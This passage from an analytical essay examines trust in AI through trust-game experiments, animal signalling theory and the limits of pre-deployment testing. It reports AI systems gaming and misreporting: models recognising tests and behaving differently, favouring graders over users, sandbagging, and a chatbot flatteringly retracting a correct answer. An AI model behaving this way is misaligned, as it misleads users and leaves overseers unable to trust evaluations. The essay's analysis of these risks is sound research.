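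Participants at first invested equally in AI and human partners, but as the game went on, they invested more often in the AI partners. They were also less likely to stop investing after an AI failed to repay them than after a human did. Successful investments affected them the same way with either kind of partner.

To explain this, Tan and colleagues used a model of *reinforcement learning*, in which a player adjusts her expectations according to results. In its simplest form, her new expectation after each round is

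*V* + *α*(*R* − *V*),

where *V* is her old expectation and *R* is 1 if the partner repaid and 0 if it did not. The *learning rate*, *α*, is the share of the surprise that she takes into account. At 0 she learns nothing, and at 1 she expects the partner to do whatever it did last time. Unlike a running count of successes and failures, this rule gives recent results more weight.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 0.6 chance that her AI partner will repay her, but it keeps the money. With a made-up learning rate of 0.3, her expectation falls to 0.6 + 0.3(0 − 0.6) = 0.42. With a rate of 0.1, it falls only to 0.54. If she invested only when her expectation was at least 0.5, she would stop investing in the first case but not in the second.

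Tan and colleagues estimated separate rates for good and bad results. Participants' rate for good results was about the same for both kinds of partner, but their rate for failures was lower with an AI than with a human. Like the unequal weights in Guo and Yang's model, a lower rate for failures can permanently distort expectations, but it makes them too high. If a partner repays one time in four, and Alice's rate is 0.3 for successes and 0.1 for failures, her expectation will vary around 0.5.

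Tan and colleagues conclude that trust in AI is more resilient than trust in humans, but it may also have been less accurate. Participants' investment in human partners fell more steeply when those partners seldom repaid, whereas the repayment rate made no significant difference to how investment in AI partners changed over time. According to the model, people also chose more randomly with AI partners. Someone who chooses at random will invest fairly often even in a partner that rarely repays, so some of the extra investment in AI may reflect experimentation rather than trust.

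These results seem to contradict research on algorithm aversion, in which people lost confidence in a program faster than in a person after the same mistake. But the mistakes in those studies were bad forecasts, which cast doubt on the program's skill. A person who keeps the money seems selfish, and participants may have taken this more personally than a machine's failure to repay. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask participants why they thought each partner had kept the money.

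### Promises and threats

Players can also learn about a partner by talking to it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested how much this helps. Between March and June 2026, 180 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games with GPT-5.2, and another 54 played with one another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Each person played seven games, and the AI began each game with no memory of the earlier ones.

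People who could not talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. Those who could chat with it once before each game cooperated in 84%, and chatting before every round raised this only to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated in 76%. The gap between AI and human partners had almost disappeared by the last three games, and the human pairs had less time to chat and played at a different university. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that people prefer cooperating with AI, but it suggests that talking can remove their reluctance to do so.

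GPT-5.2 was easy to predict. It began nearly every game by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the person had usually defected first. People who did not chat before games seem to have learned this slowly. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in their first three games and 52% in their last three. Among people who had a short chat before each game, the rate was already 79% in the first three games, higher than the others reached after several games of experience.

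People made both promises and threats to the AI, but many more promises. When they had one chat before a game, 39% of their contributions included a promise and 11% a threat to punish defection. When they could chat before every round, the shares were 27% and under 2%. People talking to another person made promises in 45% of their contributions and never made threats. They also discussed payoffs less than people talking to the AI did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people may have been copying the AI, which wrote long messages about strategy.

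Anwar and Georgalos's figures on promises and threats mainly show that someone playing against GPT-5.2 could rely on its promises but should have discounted its threats. The figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that people kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half their threats, because they combine what people wrote with what the AI wrote. In the games with a chat before every round, people made only about 14 of some 560 threats, so nearly all of the 108 threats that the researchers could check must have come from GPT-5.2. The AI also made most of the offers to cooperate if the other player did, and whoever made these offers honoured them 94% to 98% of the time. The figures do not establish how often people keep their word to a machine, although people who chatted cooperated so often that they can't have broken many promises.

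### Warmth, gender and humanlike design

Anwar and Georgalos argue that an AI partner needs no emotional language or humanlike features to win cooperation, as long as people can agree on a rule with it and it keeps to the rule. However, they did not compare a warm version of the AI with a cold one. Other experiments suggest that a partner's manner can affect what people do, even when it does little to help them predict what the partner will do.

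*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied trust in romance scams, in which a criminal wins someone's affection to take their money. In the study, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners, a human operator and a language model that hid that it was an AI. They trusted the language model more and were more likely to do as it asked, with a compliance rate of 46%. Many described it in very positive terms. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

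The experiment was small, but its result fits with Jiang and colleagues' finding that hidden bots gained nothing from being generous. Selectors in that study met a new combination of candidates each round and could not connect a bot's good behaviour with bots as a group. In the scam study, people talked at length with the same partner, so they gave it full credit for being charming and came to trust it, whether or not it was trustworthy.

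An AI partner's gender label can also affect cooperation. Bazazi et al. (2025) found this in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, in which 402 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and given different genders. Calling a program female does not change how cooperative it is, so players who respond to the label are bringing expectations from elsewhere.

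Some humanlike features change how people rate an AI without changing how they treat it. In half of the conditions in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people answered questions about their preferences, such as whether they valued fairness or efficiency more, and ChatGPT then made decisions to match. Participants thought this personalised AI represented the other person somewhat better, but they treated it no differently in the games.

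### Why the results differ

The experiments used different kinds of AI and gave people different opportunities to learn about it.

| Experiment | What controlled the AI | Rounds | How people treated AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | An early version of ChatGPT | Single rounds without feedback | Less trust and cooperation |
| Karpus and colleagues | A script that cooperated as often as people had | One | Equal trust, but less repayment in the United States |
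| Jiang and colleagues, with icons | GPT-4o | 10, with changing partners | Chose it less at first and more later |
| Tan and colleagues | A script with a fixed chance of repaying | 20 with each partner | Invested equally at first and more later |
| Anwar and Georgalos, with chat | GPT-5.2 | About 30, over seven games | At least as much cooperation |

In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, disclosing that a partner was an AI reduced trust, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, disclosure eventually increased trust. Feedback probably explains the difference. Jiang and colleagues' selectors also avoided bots at first, but then they saw how much the bots returned, whereas Dvorak and colleagues' players never learned what ChatGPT had done. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of this kind. Such disclosure may put people off AI at first, and it may help them choose better later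 only if they can find out how the AI has treated them.

People came to favour AI in experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, but only Jiang and colleagues' participants had good reason to, because GPT-4o was more generous than the human candidates. Tan and colleagues gave human and AI partners the same chances of repaying, so participants who invested more in the AI partners were responding to the label. A rise in trust alone does not show whether people are responding to the AI's behaviour or to its label.

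The experiments also produced conflicting results about first encounters. Dvorak and colleagues asked many of their players to make one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently. Karpus and colleagues gave each player only one kind of partner and told players that the AI's developers wanted it to respond to the results of its decisions much as people do. Both choices could have made trust in AI and humans more equal. But Tan and colleagues' participants met both kinds of partner and still began by trusting them equally, so whether players met one kind or both can't fully explain the conflicting results.

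People may exploit an AI less when its earnings go to a real person. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT played on behalf of real people, so cheating it took money from a person. Players returned an average of 2.35 units when ChatGPT had trusted them, only 8% less than the 2.55 they returned when a person had. Karpus and colleagues' instructions mentioned points that the AI itself could earn, and Americans repaid it less than half as often as they repaid a human. The games also differed in other ways, including how much a player could return, so a proper test would change only who received the earnings.

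Exploitation is also less tempting when the game continues. An American who cheated Karpus and colleagues' AI took 100 points and never met it again. GPT-5.2 could retaliate, and it mostly played tit-for-tat. Against a strict tit-for-tat player, someone who defects in all five rounds earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points, while someone who always cooperates earns 150. Anwar and Georgalos nevertheless estimate that 40% of people who could not chat with GPT-5.2 always defected, compared with almost none of those who could.

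## Whether lessons from animal signalling carry over to AI

Alice can learn about an assistant from repeated dealings only after she has started to rely on it. Until then, she has to judge it by what it and Bobble display. Animals face a similar problem when they choose mates, size up rivals or decide what is safe to eat. Biologists have argued for about fifty years over what keeps animal displays honest. The advice that companies should earn trust by making sacrifices resembles a position that has lost support in that debate.

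### Signals, cues and indices

A poisonous frog's bright skin is a signal because it evolved through its effect on predators, which leave bright frogs alone. A barn swallow's tail may have begun as a cue. The tail length that best suits flight differs from male to male, and *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) cites a study suggesting that this length conveys almost everything a female needs to know about a male's quality as a mate. She could therefore choose by tail length even if tails had evolved only for flying.

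An *index* is a display that an animal physically can't fake. When spiders shake a web at rivals, heavier spiders shake it more, and a light spider already shaking as hard as it can has no way to seem heavier. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give this example in *Honest signalling made simple*, but they doubt that most supposed indices are impossible to fake. For example, red deer stags with deep roars have long necks, and stags with long necks usually have big bodies. A small stag could in principle grow a long neck, but it would probably harm him in other ways more than it helped him frighten rivals.

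Biologists call a signal *honest* if it varies reliably with the quality that matters to the receiver, the animal that responds to it. This definition does not depend on the signaller's intentions. A frog can signal honestly without knowing that it is poisonous, and an edible frog with the same colours counts as a cheat even though it does not intend to deceive.

### How much mimicry receivers will tolerate

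Some edible butterflies have the same wing patterns as toxic ones. Birds should keep avoiding a pattern only if they benefit on average, so the mimics depend on the toxic species they resemble. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating an edible butterfly and loses 4 from eating a toxic one. If a share *m* of the butterflies with a certain pattern are edible, a bird that avoids them all prevents an average loss of 4(1 − *m*) per butterfly but misses an average gain of *m*. Avoidance is better for the bird until *m* reaches 0.8. Beyond that, birds that ignore the pattern do better, and it stops protecting the toxic butterflies as well as the mimics.

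Alice's stakes have the same ratio, since she would lose four times as much by trusting a dishonest company as she would gain by trusting an honest one. But the butterfly's pattern warns birds away, whereas a company's reassuring display encourages Alice to trust it. Because of this difference, a bird can sensibly heed warnings even when almost four in five are false, while Alice can sensibly heed assurances only when fewer than one in five is false.

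The butterflies also help to reconcile two claims about how much honesty signalling requires. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argued that signals need only be honest "on average", while *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) says that they need not be honest even on average. In this example, most of the warnings can be false as long as the birds still gain on average by responding.

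Receivers sometimes respond to a display only because it resembles something else. An anglerfish's lure, for example, looks like prey. Fish that approach it gain nothing, but they haven't evolved to avoid it, because anglerfish are rare compared with real prey.

### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

Darwin thought that showy displays such as the peacock's train evolved despite harming the birds' survival, because they brought enough extra matings to make up for it. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that such displays evolve *because* they are harmful. A peacock that survives with a huge train has passed a test that a weaker bird would fail. Zahavi later argued that all reliable signals must be costly, even wasteful, and called this the *handicap principle*. Penn and Számadó recount in *The Handicap Principle* (2019) that the idea was very controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published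 a mathematical model that he said vindicated it.

In Grafen's main example, a male's fitness, or success in surviving and reproducing, is

*w* = *p*ʳ × *q*ᵃ.

Here *q* is the male's quality and *a* is how strongly he advertises it. His chance of surviving is *q*ᵃ, which falls as he advertises more. The females' response to him is *p*, and *r* determines how much mating success that response brings.

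Suppose a strong male with a quality of 0.7 and a weak male with a quality of 0.5 each raise their advertising from 1 to 2. The strong male's chance of surviving falls from 0.7 to 0.49, a loss of 30%, and the weak male's falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of 50%. If the stronger display also multiplies a male's mating success by 1.7, the strong male's fitness rises from 0.7 to 0.83, while the weak male's falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Only the strong male gains by advertising more, so females can rely on the display.

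Biologists widely accepted this as proof of the handicap principle, and it became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own model. The weak male refrains from copying the strong male's display because he would lose more than he gained, not because of the cost the strong male bears. Grafen showed that an honest signal can be costly, but it doesn't follow that the cost makes it honest. Számadó and colleagues compare that inference to reasoning that because Jill got sunburnt in Egypt, Jack must have got his sunburn there too.

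Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to both an honest sender and a cheat:

| Signal | Honest sender's net gain | Cheat's net gain | Is it reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the honest 0 and a cheat 12 | 10 | −2 | Yes |
| Costs both 8 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Brings the honest an extra 1 and costs a cheat 12 | 11 | −2 | Yes |

Honest senders give up the most when the signal costs both senders 8, but that is the only signal the receiver learns nothing from. The same comparison appears in Spence's model of education.

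In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) gave a general proof that what an honest sender loses by producing a signal can take any value, even a negative one (a gain), without affecting whether the signal stays honest. They prefer the term *trade-offs* because whether to cheat depends on what a sender would gain as well as what it would lose.

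A signal can be reliable even if it does the same harm to every sender, as long as honest senders gain more from being believed. Suppose begging attracts predators, which does 8 units of harm to any chick that begs, and a meal is worth 10 units to a hungry chick and 5 to a full one. Only the hungry chick benefits from begging. Alice's case is the reverse, because a thief gains more from her trust than an honest company does. A display that cost either of them slightly more than the honest company's profit for a year would deter only the honest company.

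Paper wasps may come close to the free signal in the table. According to Chisausky and colleagues, wasps with more broken facial markings are better fighters, and the markings probably take very few resources to produce. But a poor fighter with a good fighter's face suffers more aggression from other wasps, a penalty that doesn't arise if no wasp cheats.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022) reported an experiment on people. Some players, assigned high or low quality at random, could send a strong or weak signal to ask another player for a resource. The experimenters varied whether the strong signal cost high-quality players something, cost them nothing or paid them. Separately, they varied whether sending it involved no trade-off, the same trade-off for everyone, or a worse one for low-quality players. Players signalled honestly whenever the trade-off was worse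 for low-quality players, regardless of what the signal cost or paid high-quality players. When the trade-off wasn't worse for low-quality players, costly signals were not honest. The experiment tests the logic cleanly, but because the experimenters set the payoffs, it can't show which payoffs keep signals honest in animals such as peacocks.

The peacock is less clear evidence than the critics suggest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* cites studies in which the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster. But a strong male may be able to grow a long train and still take off fast, much as rich people tend to own both big houses and big cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car. Számadó and his co-authors use this reasoning to explain why trade-offs are often hard to see. Comparing males therefore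 can't show whether a given male would fly better with a shorter train.

### What defenders of costly signalling still claim

Chisausky and colleagues accept that animals can signal honestly without losing anything by it, and that Zahavi's general principle is therefore false. They defend a narrower *handicap hypothesis*, that signals can stay honest because cheats lose more than honest senders do. In their view, whether honest senders also lose something depends on how the loss increases as a display grows. Honest senders lose almost nothing if the loss jumps at the point where the display becomes an exaggeration, but every sender loses something if it rises smoothly. They explain both cases with the same reasoning.

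Grafen has since moved in this direction. In his later model with Biernaskie and Perry, each male has a tail length that suits his flight best, and this length is greater for better males. A poor male who grows a good male's tail is therefore further from his own best length than the good male is. On the model's standard scale, if the best length rises by 2 units for each unit of quality, the best males grow tails only about half a unit longer than their best length. If it rises by half a unit, poor males can copy good ones more easily, and the best males have to exceed their best length by about 2 units. Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that heavy handicaps and cues that impose almost no burden are two ends of one continuum.

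Both sides would therefore agree about every row of the table, but they still disagree about whether "handicap" is a useful word and how often honest signalling is very costly. Számadó and his co-authors insist that the word matters, because it led biologists to spend years measuring what signals cost without measuring what cheats stood to gain. On how often honesty is very costly, one of the defenders has evidence that favours the critics. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated the evolution of signalling in a standard game and found that costly handicaps were unlikely to evolve when partly honest signalling was also possible. In this partly honest signalling, called a *hybrid equilibrium*, some cheats send the signal and receivers believe it only some of the time.

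### Advice to bear costs

Goodman and Milne proposed that developers of medical AI accept the burdens of openness, and other writers give institutions similar advice about showing that they are trustworthy. The biologists were not writing about institutions, so applying their criticism to this advice is an inference, but the same reasoning applies. Sacrifice alone is poor evidence of trustworthiness, since a rich but careless developer can afford the testing centre.

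The advice still applies where the burden falls mainly on those with something to hide. For example, a careful developer can easily open its records to inspectors because it already keeps a log of its system's faults for its own engineers. Showing the log takes it little extra work, while a careless developer would have to invent one and keep it consistent under questioning. In the terms of Biernaskie and colleagues' model, the log is a strong cue that needs little exaggeration. A signal can also be informative when honest institutions and cheats spend the same amount on it, if the honest ones expect to be trusted for longer.

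It also follows that nobody should try to make honesty expensive. A regulator could pay for safety audits without making the certificates less informative, as long as an unsound developer would still have to spend more on fixing or hiding its faults than it could gain from being trusted. Small developers could then afford to show that they were careful.

### Fluency and warmth

People who speak easily and precisely about a difficult subject have usually thought about it, so their fluency is a sign that they understand it. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that this doesn't hold for language models, because they write as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right. It calls their fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals", meaning that these are real characteristics of the system but don't imply what they would in a person. People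 have learned to discount an advertiser's boasts, which obviously take little effort and serve the advertiser's interests. They have less obvious reason to discount a chatbot's attentive answer, because it looks as though it took effort and the chatbot has no visible stake in whether they believe it.

Maynard's argument is conceptual, and he ran no experiments. But it fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length added no accuracy. Maynard's own paper is a small example of the problem. *Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) links to an account in which Maynard describes writing the paper with AI, so readers have to judge its argument and can't take its polish as a sign of how much work he put in.

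But his term doesn't fit biologists' usage very well. For them, an honest signal has to vary with the quality the receiver cares about, and a model's fluency varies little with whether its answer is true. Warmth may be a signal after all. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, so the chatbots' warmth exists at least partly because of its effect on the people judging them. That is what makes a display a signal, though in the critics' terms this one has no trade-off to keep it honest.

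### Training on approval

Animal displays also spread because receivers like them. But peahens can't lengthen a train directly, and a peacock with a longer train still has to feed himself and escape tigers. A developer can train a model on the approval of the people who judge its answers until it produces whatever they like, and pleasing them doesn't endanger the model. In Grafen's formula, advertising would increase without reducing survival. Maynard describes this training and expects it to produce flattery, but the comparison with Grafen's formula is an inference.

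Mishra, for example, showed Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a picture based on a well-known illusion in which two equal circles look unequal, but he had made one circle larger. Claude correctly said that the circles differed. When he asked whether this wasn't the famous illusion, Claude apologised and said, wrongly, that they were the same size. If a person had backed down, Mishra might have supposed that she had looked again. He attributes Claude's apology to training data in which apologies tend to follow challenges. One exchange can't show how common this is or exactly what caused it, but it does show that a chatbot can apologise without having corrected a mistake.

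If raters checked each answer against the facts, a pleasing falsehood would lose approval, which would restore a trade-off. This would work only on questions the raters could check.

### Copies, replacements and two signallers

Animals and AI differ in several other ways that Maynard doesn't discuss, and what follows about them is inference from the signalling models. One difference is that signals can be copied faster in AI. A careless developer can copy a careful one's safety page in an afternoon, while natural selection takes many generations to give one butterfly species another's pattern.

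Displays of ability are harder to copy. If Alice watches the assistant solve a new problem she has given it, with nobody secretly helping, she has seen something close to a spider showing its weight by shaking its web. A capable system might still hide what it can do, just as a heavy spider could shake the web gently, so she learns only the minimum it can do. There is no equivalent display of willingness, because an assistant that will steal her savings next year can still manage them well today.

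Another difference is that a wasp keeps the same face and body, so a rival that tests it learns about the wasp it will meet next time. Bobble can replace the model behind the assistant without changing the assistant's name. A certificate for an AI system should therefore identify the version the auditor tested, and lapse when the developer replaces that version.

With AI, the party that makes the display may also not be the one that bears the consequences. A peacock grows his own train and runs the risks himself. Alice's assistant talks to her, but Bobble would pay any fine. A fine for false advertising gives Bobble a reason to advertise truthfully, but it affects what the assistant says only if Bobble can train or restrict the assistant to match. As Maynard notes, the organisation that deploys an AI may have an interest in being believed even when the AI shows none. If Alice sees no motive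 in the assistant's manner, she may forget to consider whether Bobble has one.

### How fast people can adapt

Predators have had a very long time to evolve responses to warning colours, while most people have talked to chatbots for only a few years. Maynard thinks this difference matters less than it might, because much human scepticism is learned. People came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount fluent machines too if they can find a pattern to learn from.

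Some evidence suggests that people haven't yet adapted to persuasion by AI. Mass persuasion usually fails, but according to Maynard, a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models found that messages written by AI changed attitudes more than those written by humans. The study measured only short-term changes on particular topics. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) cites research finding that people can detect bias and incoherence in AI answers, but that fluency often makes them less watchful.

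People might still respond to fluency for perhaps the same reason that prey still approach an anglerfish's lure. When nearly all fluent writing came from people, readers were usually right to treat it as a sign of thought, and a few machine-written texts would not have changed that. As the share of machine-written text grows, the habit becomes less useful, and readers have more reason and more opportunity to lose it.

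### Where the comparison holds

The comparison with animal signalling works better for companies competing for customers than for a single chatbot's manner. Companies have money and reputations to lose, so penalties can deter them from cheating, much as attacks by other wasps deter a weak wasp from signalling strength. Outside testers who challenge a developer's claims have the same role as the attacking wasps. If developers expect to be challenged, honest ones need not spend much to be believed.

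Customers also choose between partners, as peahens do. In a study by Jiang and colleagues, players came to prefer generous bots once icons showed them which candidates were bots. The choice always depends on the alternatives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* proposes that people turn to AI when they distrust the humans available to them. An AI adviser may therefore gain customers because human advisers have behaved badly, even if it has given no sign that it is trustworthy itself.

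Mimicry and scepticism can coexist in a hybrid equilibrium like the one Kane and Zollman studied. Suppose that half of all developers are honest, that being trusted is worth 10 to each developer, and that a reassuring display costs an honest developer nothing and a dishonest one 4. If customers always believed the display, every dishonest developer would copy it and make a net gain of 6. But if customers with Alice's stakes believe it only 40% of the time, a dishonest developer's expected benefit is 4, the same as the cost of the display, so it does equally well by copying or staying out. If a quarter of the dishonest developers copy, 80% of displays come from honest developers. This is exactly Alice's threshold, so customers have no reason to become more or less trusting.

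Now suppose AI makes the display easier to fake, so copying it costs only 1. In the new equilibrium, a quarter of dishonest developers still copy it, but customers believe it only 10% of the time. Honest developers bear the loss, because their expected gain from the display falls from 4 to 1. This assumes that customers know how many displays are false. Until they notice that copying has become cheaper, they will keep believing 40% of displays, and every dishonest developer can expect to gain 3 by copying the display.

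## Whether tests foretell how a system will behave in use

Alice can judge the assistant by more than what Bobble displays. Because the assistant is software, she could run a copy of it in a sandbox, a closed environment where nothing it does affects the outside world, and watch how it handles an account that holds no real money. She couldn't do this with a human adviser. Developers, governments and auditors run such tests on AI systems, often before the public can use them. How much they learn depends on whether the copy behaves in the test as the original will in use.

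### Running a copy first

Kovařík and colleagues, who invented Alice and Bobble, call this *simulation* and ask what happens when it costs money. Bobble shares part of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it and see whether the assistant will honour the deal or steal. The other payoffs are the same as before: Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000 if the assistant honours the deal, but if it steals, Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000.

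Alice can't settle on simulating every time. If she did, Bobble would always be honest, and she could save 7 by trusting it blindly. But if she always trusted it blindly, Bobble would steal. In the equilibrium with trust, each side therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

Let *d* be the probability that Bobble has told the assistant to steal. On average, Alice gets

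25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if she trusts blindly, and

25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates first,

because after a simulation she walks away from a thief and loses only the programmer's fee. The two amounts are equal when 100*d* = 7, so *d* is 0.07. If Bobble stole less often than that, she would stop simulating, and if it stole more often, she would never trust it blindly.

Bobble gets 25 from being honest, whether or not Alice simulates. Stealing gets it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. Stealing therefore gets it the same average as honesty, 25, when she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6. She simulates the other 5/6 of the time.

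Alice's average gain is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, and Bobble's is 25. Without simulation, both would have had nothing. Alice still loses her savings whenever Bobble steals and she hasn't simulated, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

If simulation costs *c* instead of 7, the same steps give *d* = *c*/100 and an average gain for Alice of 25 − 1.25*c*. Her gain reaches zero when *c* is 20.

| Cost of simulating | Chance that Bobble steals | How often Alice simulates | Alice's average gain |
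|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5/6 | 23.75 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 5/6 | 16.25 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 5/6 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 5/6 | 0 |

When simulation costs 20, Bobble is honest with probability 0.8, exactly Alice's trust threshold. If it costs more, she does better by walking away. Below 20, making simulation cheaper reduces how often Bobble steals, but Alice doesn't simulate more often, because how often she simulates depends only on what Bobble would gain by stealing.

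Even cheap simulation doesn't guarantee trust. If Alice thinks Bobble would steal more than 72% of the time, she expects to gain less from discovering that the assistant is honest than the 7 the test costs, so she walks away without testing it. Bobble then has no reason to change the assistant's instructions.

### When simulation does harm, or no good

Kovařík and colleagues proved that if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, easy enough simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both sides. Where cooperation depends on keeping a secret, simulation can harm both sides. In one of their examples, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. One partner would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. A wrong guess among the 456,976 possible passwords would send the other partner to jail, so she wouldn't try. If she could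 easily simulate his choice, she would learn the password and take his money. He expects this and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100.

AI developers have a similar worry. The access that would let Alice check the assistant might also let a competitor copy it.

Alice's simulation also revealed exactly what the assistant would do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied a robot whose random choices nobody can predict, so a simulation reveals only how likely it is to be honest. In their version, honest dealing earns Alice and the robot's owner, Bob, 20 each, and theft moves 100 from Alice to Bob. Alice should trust the robot if it is honest more than 100/120, or about 83%, of the time.

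Bob therefore has no reason to offer a robot that is always honest. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she can't get the money back, so she will accept a robot that is honest slightly more than 83% of the time, because she still gains a little by accepting. But that gain is less than the 2 she paid. She can work this out in advance, so she doesn't simulate and walks away, just as she would if simulation were impossible.

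Simulating the robot becomes useful again if Alice can trust it partially, for example by using a safer bank with higher taxes. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot is honest, and Alice loses 25 if it steals. She now prefers full trust only if the robot is honest at least 75/85, or about 88%, of the time. Bob earns more from full trust, so he usually keeps the robot honest at that rate. Alice then gains about 5.9 on average, which is enough to cover the simulation. This works only if the robot can't tell how far she is trusting it.

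The sequel more closely matches the situation of someone testing a language model. Such models usually choose their words partly at random, so one run may go well and the next badly. A tester can estimate how often a model misbehaves but can't be sure what it will do next time.

### A system that can tell it is in a test

Everything so far assumes that the assistant can't tell it is in a simulation, or can't act on that knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues thought this might be hard to guarantee as AI agents become more capable.

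With Alice's original payoffs, trust breaks down even if the assistant recognises only a small share of simulations. Suppose the assistant behaves honestly when it recognises a simulation, steals otherwise, and never mistakes real use for a simulation. If it recognises a share *r* of simulations, Bobble can expect 150*r* from theft even if Alice simulates every time, which is more than the 25 Bobble would get from honesty when *r* is above 1/6. Alice could simulate several times and trust the assistant only if it was honest in every run. If it recognised half of all simulations at random, it would pass three in a row only one time in eight, but three runs would cost 21, which is more than Alice can afford. If the assistant recognised something about the set-up itself, it would pass every run.

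Since 2025, system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, have described models whose written reasoning includes remarks that a scenario looks like a test. Outside evaluators have reported the same thing. These remarks are an imperfect measure of whether a model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without writing so, or may describe a real user's request as a possible test.

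Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its joint work with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what models do, though a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way. The two organisations also found that, as training by reward goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. This suggests how models could come to behave differently in tests without a dishonest developer, since a model rewarded for satisfying graders can earn more reward by noticing signs that it is being graded.

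Testers can respond by making tests look more like real work or by examining what models did in real work. They can also read a model's reasoning, though that helps only if the reasoning shows what the model is about to do.

### How institutions form their forecasts

Most customers can't run tests like these, so they depend on institutions that can. Developers do much of the testing themselves. As NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, evaluators typically give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying. Developers fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release the model. This improves the product, but a model corrected until it passes certain scenarios may have improved only on those scenarios.

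Tests have also had to change with the technology. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots answering a user's question. An agent that works through a long task has many more chances to go wrong. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

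Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), test some models before release. They have no product to sell, but they depend on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how, in April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and said its own testers had confirmed the fix. AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. AISI's earlier results were still evidence about the version it had tested.

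Outside testers often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects examples from the companies' and testers' own documents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on two early versions of GPT-5.5. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before the model's launch.

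Developers also write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They might argue that a model can't do serious damage, or that they would notice in time if it tried. Critics can then attack each step of the argument separately.

The reliability of an argument depends heavily on how its steps fit together. Suppose an argument has five steps, each with a 0.95 chance of being right. If all five must be right and their errors are independent, the chance that the argument holds is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If instead two of the steps are independent safeguards and either is enough, the chance that at least one works is 0.9975. A model that recognises tests could undermine both safeguards at once, by performing below its ability in evaluations and behaving well when it detects signs of monitoring.

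Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in such arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. The conclusion could still have been right, but it rested partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

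### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose Bobble runs the assistant 300 times in a sandbox and it never steals. If it actually stole in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 honest runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely. So 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate per trial. With *n* trials and no failures, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

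A bound of 1% is low enough for Alice's threshold of 0.8, but too high for a system that will do a million tasks, because it allows 10,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in ten thousand tries, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

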